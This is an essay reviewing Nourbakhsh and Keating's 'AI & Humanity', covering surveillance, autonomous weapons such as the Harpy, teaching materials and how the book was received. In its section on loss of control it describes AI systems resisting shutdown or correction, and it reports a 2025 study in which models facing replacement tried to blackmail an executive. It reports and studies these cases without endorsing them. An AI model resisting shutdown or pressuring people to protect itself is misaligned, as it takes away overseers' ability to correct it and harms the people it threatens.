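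Apartheid shows more clearly how harmless data becomes dangerous. Black South Africans had to carry passbooks, and a policeman had to stop a person to check one. With trip records, an official could see, without stopping anyone, who stayed overnight in an area reserved for whites or which cars gathered outside an activist's house. Removing names would not help much, since few people share both a home and a workplace with anyone else. Keating points out that engineers would collect the same records to improve safety and plan routes. A law that sorts people by race would make those records a means of oppression, and that law existed before the computers. The government did computerize its population records, with equipment from foreign companies including IBM.

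A case from 2025 resembles Keating's first example. In August the Guardian and its partners reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft investigated, found evidence supporting parts of the report, and in September cut off some of the unit's services. The case supports her worry that an army can turn commercial technology on a population it controls. It also shows that a supplier can refuse service, although Microsoft acted only after journalists exposed the practice.

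### The Harpy and the decision to attack

The Harpy circles in search of radar, comparing the signals it detects with a stored list of radar types. When a signal matches, it dives at the source and explodes. People choose the area, the time and the kinds of target, but not the particular radar, and they may not know whether one is there.

Penguin Random House describes the Harpy as "semi-autonomous", but the label is debatable. The Harpy meets the US Defense Department's definition of an autonomous weapon because, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A government that wants to keep such weapons while promising human control has a reason to call them "semi-autonomous".

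This is partly a question about agency. The commander has acted by launching the weapon, but she has given up the chance to look at the target and change her mind. If the radar stands beside a clinic, nobody may notice. Keating cites the anthropologist Lucy Suchman and the roboticist Noel Sharkey on the danger of leaving consequential decisions to automated systems. Their paper's title refers to "wishful mnemonics", an old computing term for naming software after the human ability its programmer hopes it has. "Target recognition" is an example. The Harpy matches signals but cannot judge whether an attack is justified.

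Dehumanization is harder to define. Bender (2026) quotes the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner, who says it happens when people are "depicted, regarded, or treated as not human or less human". The Harpy attacks radar equipment without taking any account of the crew beside it. A weapon that identified people by body shape or movement would go further by reducing a person to a pattern that triggers an attack.

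But older weapons did this too. A landmine explodes when something presses on it, and an artillery crew may never see the people it kills. Soldiers have also committed massacres out of hatred or fear, which a machine does not feel. Defenders of autonomous weapons can reasonably argue that a more accurate machine would kill fewer civilians. Opponents can reply that a soldier can refuse an order, and that a leader who needs fewer soldiers depends on fewer people's consent. That seems to me the strongest form of the power argument here, and making the weapons more accurate would not answer it.

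Governments have discussed these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. In 2023 they gave an expert group until 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement, but the group works by consensus, so one state can block it. In late 2025 more than 150 countries backed a General Assembly resolution on the subject, but the United States and Russia voted against it. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. Many countries favor banning autonomous weapons that people cannot adequately control and regulating the others. They would still have to decide whether choosing an area and a time, as the Harpy's operators do, counts as adequate control.

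### Human power or loss of control

Nourbakhsh and Keating began their 2018 article with headlines about machines threatening human existence and asked, "But what is really at stake?" They suspected that careless language was adding to the alarm, and wondered whether people were imagining machines far more capable than the real ones.

In every case so far, people made the choices: managers set the targets or bought the software that did, and governments decided whom to watch. Talk of a threat from "AI" can obscure these people's role, much as the name "Watson" obscured the role of the doctors behind its advice. It can also draw attention away from existing remedies, such as unions, privacy law and arms control. On this view, the way to prevent a disaster is to restrain the company that builds the machine, because even a machine that escaped its makers would first need a company to build it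 and give it access to money, networks or weapons.

Researchers who worry about loss of control can accept all of that. They argue that developers train AI systems without being able to specify or verify exactly what goals result. A system will usually achieve more of its goal, whatever that is, if it keeps running and gains resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if someone switches it off. A system much more capable than its overseers might therefore resist correction, even though nobody had told it to and nobody would benefit. Someone who always asks who gains could miss this danger, because everyone might lose. Sharing power more equally would not remove the danger if the people in charge still could not control the system.

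There is also less reason now than in 2018 to suspect that people are overestimating the machines. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark of economically valuable tasks on which AI matched or beat professionals nearly half the time, and newer systems are more capable. Ability alone does not show that a system would resist its owners, but in 2025 researchers at Anthropic placed models from several companies in a fictional firm that planned to replace them, and many of the models tried to blackmail an executive. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options and reported no such behavior in real use.

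The two dangers can exist together, and a rushed company could cause both. The disagreement is over whether human power is the chief danger, and a rhetorical question about headlines does not settle it. Investigations of real accidents would help, if they could show whether an AI system was following instructions, whether someone had cut corners, or whether the system had worked against careful operators. If developers with plenty of time, outside scrutiny and no commercial pressure still could not reliably correct their systems, that would be strong evidence for the separate danger. If they succeeded where hurried competitors failed, Nourbakhsh and Keating's emphasis on human power would look much stronger.

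## Teaching with the book, and how it was received

Nourbakhsh and Keating wrote for readers who may know nothing about robotics or literary criticism. The library catalog's summary of *AI & humanity* (2019) recommends the book to undergraduates in any subject and suggests that it also suits younger students and more advanced courses. The authors also took the subject to people outside universities, in a Chautauqua panel with David Danks that covered scientific, corporate and personal responsibility for technology, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI and Humanity at Chautauqua 2020* (2020).

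### What the book gives a teacher

The chapters follow the order of a semester or trimester course. The book includes sample assignments and grading rubrics, which teachers can change to suit their classes. It is also a guide to other texts, plays, films and artworks, so a class needs more than the book. Anyone can read Douglass's memoir free online, but students would have to buy or borrow *Mindless*.

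Penguin Random House also lists discussion questions, reading lists, journal writing and concept mapping. A journal lets students record their views before a discussion changes them. A student might write in September that her phone "understands" her, then reread the sentence in November after studying the word's history.

In *Teaching Artificial Intelligence and Humanity*, Keating and Nourbakhsh planned for students to use terms from the keyword books to draw concept maps, diagrams in which labeled arrows connect words, showing what a technology does to society. A student who draws an arrow from "employer" to "worker" has to choose a label for it, and "monitors" and "protects" lead to very different arguments. In the closing "futuring" assignment, each group would use several media and work out an ethics for the future it imagined. That must be hard to grade, since a story about the future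 can be good without being likely.

### The plays and television episodes

Keating wrote in *Liberal Education* that students in the seminar read *R.U.R.* and compared it with Jordan Harrison's play *Marjorie Prime*. She wanted them to consider how each play treats humanlike machines, personhood and the power people have over one another.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first performed in 1921, introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labor. Its robots are made of artificial flesh and look human. Helena Glory, a visitor to the factory, mistakes a robot secretary for a woman and then the managers for robots. The factory's director, Domin, expects robots to make goods so cheap that nobody will have to work. Later the robots revolt and kill everyone except one man, a builder who still works with his hands.

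*Marjorie Prime* is a much quieter play. Marjorie, who is 85 and losing her memory, talks to a computer likeness of her dead husband, which learns about him from what the family tells it. She can give it a better version of the past to repeat, and her family can leave out the worst parts. Power in this play belongs to whoever decides what the likeness will remember, and through it what Marjorie will remember.

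The class also watched two episodes of the British series *Black Mirror*. In "Be Right Back", a woman buys an imitation of her dead partner, built from his messages and later given a body. She cannot accept it as him, partly because it obeys her. Companies now sell chatbots made from dead people's messages, which today's students could compare with the episode. In "Hated in the Nation", robotic bees pollinate Britain's flowers until a hacker uses them to kill people the public has condemned online. Keating used it to teach about autonomous weapons, but it would also suit a class on surveillance, because the government in the story has been spying through the bees.

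A drawback of these choices is that three of the four works are about machines that can pass for people, whereas the hiring algorithms and data networks that worried Keating look nothing like people. Students who meet AI through *R.U.R.* may come to expect a humanoid rebel, which would encourage the personification that she and Nourbakhsh criticized in coverage of Watson. A teacher can counter this by asking about the humans in each story, such as who owns the factory and who profits from the dead man's likeness. Keating also had students consider the plays alongside Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to a humanoid robot. She called the grant a stunt, and it probably depended on the robot looking human.

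### A sample class

The following class is an illustration and does not come from the book or the seminar's syllabus. Its keyword is "labor", and it pairs *R.U.R.* with the history of the cotton gin, one of the machines the seminar studied.

Before class, students read the opening of the play and write a journal entry on what Domin means by work. He tells Helena that a worker does not need to feel happy or play the violin, so the robots' designer left out everything that did not help them work. The class then closely reads a passage about robots that suddenly drop whatever they are holding and grind their teeth. The managers call this a breakdown and destroy the robots, but Helena thinks it is a sign of a soul. Students list the words each side uses and ask what the managers would have to give up if Helena were right.

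Next, a computing student explains the gin. Wire teeth on a turning cylinder pull cotton fibers through slots too narrow for the seeds. A person could clean about a pound of short-fibered cotton a day by hand, and an early gin about fifty. But cheaper cleaning made the crop so profitable that planters wanted many more people to grow and pick it. The number of people enslaved in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860, though the gin was not the only cause.

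Students now work in pairs, one from the humanities and one from computing, and draw a concept map with "labor" in the middle. From the play alone, many would draw an arrow labeled "replaces" from "machine" to "worker". The cotton gin does not fit that arrow, because it replaced workers at one task and increased the demand for them at others. To explain why the extra work fell to enslaved people, the students have to add the planters and the law to the map. They can finish by choosing a current AI system and checking which of their arrows apply to it.

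The students should also mark which arrows come from Čapek's play and which come from historical records, since the arrows look the same once drawn. Otherwise the exercise could teach them to treat the play as evidence about machines.

### The interview archive

The book's companion website links to a collection of filmed interviews, which launched in early 2020 with videos and transcripts of 22 people, according to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Related Textbook, "AI and Humanity" Will Be Published Next Month* (2020). The interviewees discuss how AI might affect society over the next ten to twenty years. Nourbakhsh called them "the founders of the field" and said he wanted them to be critical analysts of it.

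Daniela Rus, who directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, hopes that machines will take over routine chores. She imagines robots bringing fresh produce to her door every day and garbage cans that take themselves out. Her picture appeals to the person at home but leaves out the people who now deliver groceries or collect garbage for a living.

The Harvard computer scientist Barbara Grosz is more interested in how people and machines divide the work. Companies often make callers talk to a computer first and pass them to a person only when something goes wrong. Grosz would have a person answer, with a computer to help, and thinks this would be better "all around". The customer-support assistant that Brynjolfsson and his co-authors studied works much the same way. Callers and employees might well prefer her design, but a company that wants to pay fewer employees has a reason to have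 the computer answer first.

Moshe Vardi of Rice University opposes giving human rights to robots or corporations and says, "We are eroding human rights by giving them away to other things." This is too general, because giving a right to one party does not always take something from another. A corporation's right to own a warehouse need not take anything from the people who work there, but its right to keep injury records private might hurt an employee who needed those records to prove a claim.

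Rus focuses on what machines could do for people, while Grosz and Vardi are more concerned with what people might lose through bad design or bad law. A class could use the three interviews to practice asking who benefits. The archive would be more useful for this if it included people subject to AI systems, such as warehouse workers or hospital patients. The people announced at the launch were senior academics and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, though Nourbakhsh planned to keep adding more.

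It is unclear whether the AI & Humanity Archive is still online. Keating's curriculum vitae of May 2026 lists it, with the World Economic Forum and the engineering association IEEE among its sponsors, but gives no link. A third-party site listed the archive's 46-minute video interview with Manuela Veloso, a Carnegie Mellon roboticist, with 463 plays four years after its release. That count suggests a small audience, and the listing does not show whether the transcripts, which students would need for close reading, are still available.

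### Reviews and use

Michael Falk wrote the main scholarly review, published in *Digital Scholarship in the Humanities* in 2021. In a short Goodreads review in August 2020, he called the idea behind the book "great" and said he would certainly take inspiration from it if he were designing a similar course. But he found the suggestions, as the book presents them, "a little underdeveloped".

The book is short, with 143 numbered pages, or fewer than 24 for each of its six chapters even counting the appendices and index. That is reasonable for a course text, since students have other reading to do and a teacher can develop an idea in class. But Falk was writing as someone who might design such a course, and a course designer should be better able than most readers to expand on a brief discussion. If he wanted more, a teacher new to the subject probably would too.

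At Carnegie Mellon, the course could fill gaps in the book. Students had a roboticist and a literary scholar as teachers, heard guests such as Lucy Suchman, and visited companies developing self-driving cars. A literature teacher working alone at a small college would have to rely much more on the book itself. So would a general reader, who has no class in which to try the exercises.

Other scholarly reviews are scarce, and there is little sign that teachers elsewhere have assigned the book. Twelve people had rated it on Goodreads, nearly all with three or four stars out of five. Besides Falk, only one person had written a review there, crediting the book with raising important questions about posthuman experience and the collection of people's data.

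The textbook came out at a bad time. Its seminar had already ended, having last run in fall 2019, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Past Grand Challenge Seminars*. Universities across the United States also closed their campuses because of Covid-19 the month the book came out.

Nourbakhsh and Keating's ideas may have spread further through talks. In March 2021 Keating led a workshop at Ursinus College on building courses that combine computer science and the humanities, and in 2023 she gave a keynote and advised faculty at Utah Tech. Since 2021 she has taught a course called "Digital Humanity" every fall at the University of Pittsburgh. The course title is similar to the book's, but that doesn't mean her students read the book.

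No published study seems to have measured what students in the seminar learned. The catalog's summary mentions "accolades from the diverse student body" without giving any figures, and students can enjoy a course without learning much from it. Keating was impressed by the four students in the 2019 research course, who had gone from taking in ideas to leading the discussion. But students who take a follow-up course are likely to be among the keenest, so their progress is weak evidence of how much the rest of the class learned.

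Researchers could test the course's effect fairly easily by having students read a news story about an AI system before and after the course, pick out the words that personify the system, and name the people whose decisions the story leaves out. Students in an ordinary AI course could do the same for comparison. Because Keating and Nourbakhsh hoped to influence a student's whole degree, the researchers would also need to test both groups again in their final year.

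### Later seminars at Carnegie Mellon

The university has since offered first-year students several other seminars on AI. One in spring 2022 was about bias in automated decisions. Another, in 2024 and 2025, took its central image from the title of *Black Mirror*. It compared how a blank screen reflects its user with how technology and the mind reflect each other.

Raja Sooriamurthi and Gang Liu's spring 2026 seminar on AI, humanity and creativity is the closest in name to Nourbakhsh and Keating's course. The description of the earlier course began with the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 prediction of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, and then turned to slavery and colonialism. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the newer course covers how AI changes people's ideas of intelligence, creativity and knowledge, and how the humanities should adapt.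 It addresses power mainly through the worry that biased systems could threaten cultural diversity. Students write reflective essays, hold structured debates and work on projects in teams drawn from different cultures and disciplines.

These later courses have different instructors, and none of their descriptions mentions the original seminar. After ChatGPT's release, almost any university had reason to start a course on AI and the humanities, so the similar title is not evidence that the 2026 seminar developed from Nourbakhsh and Keating's.
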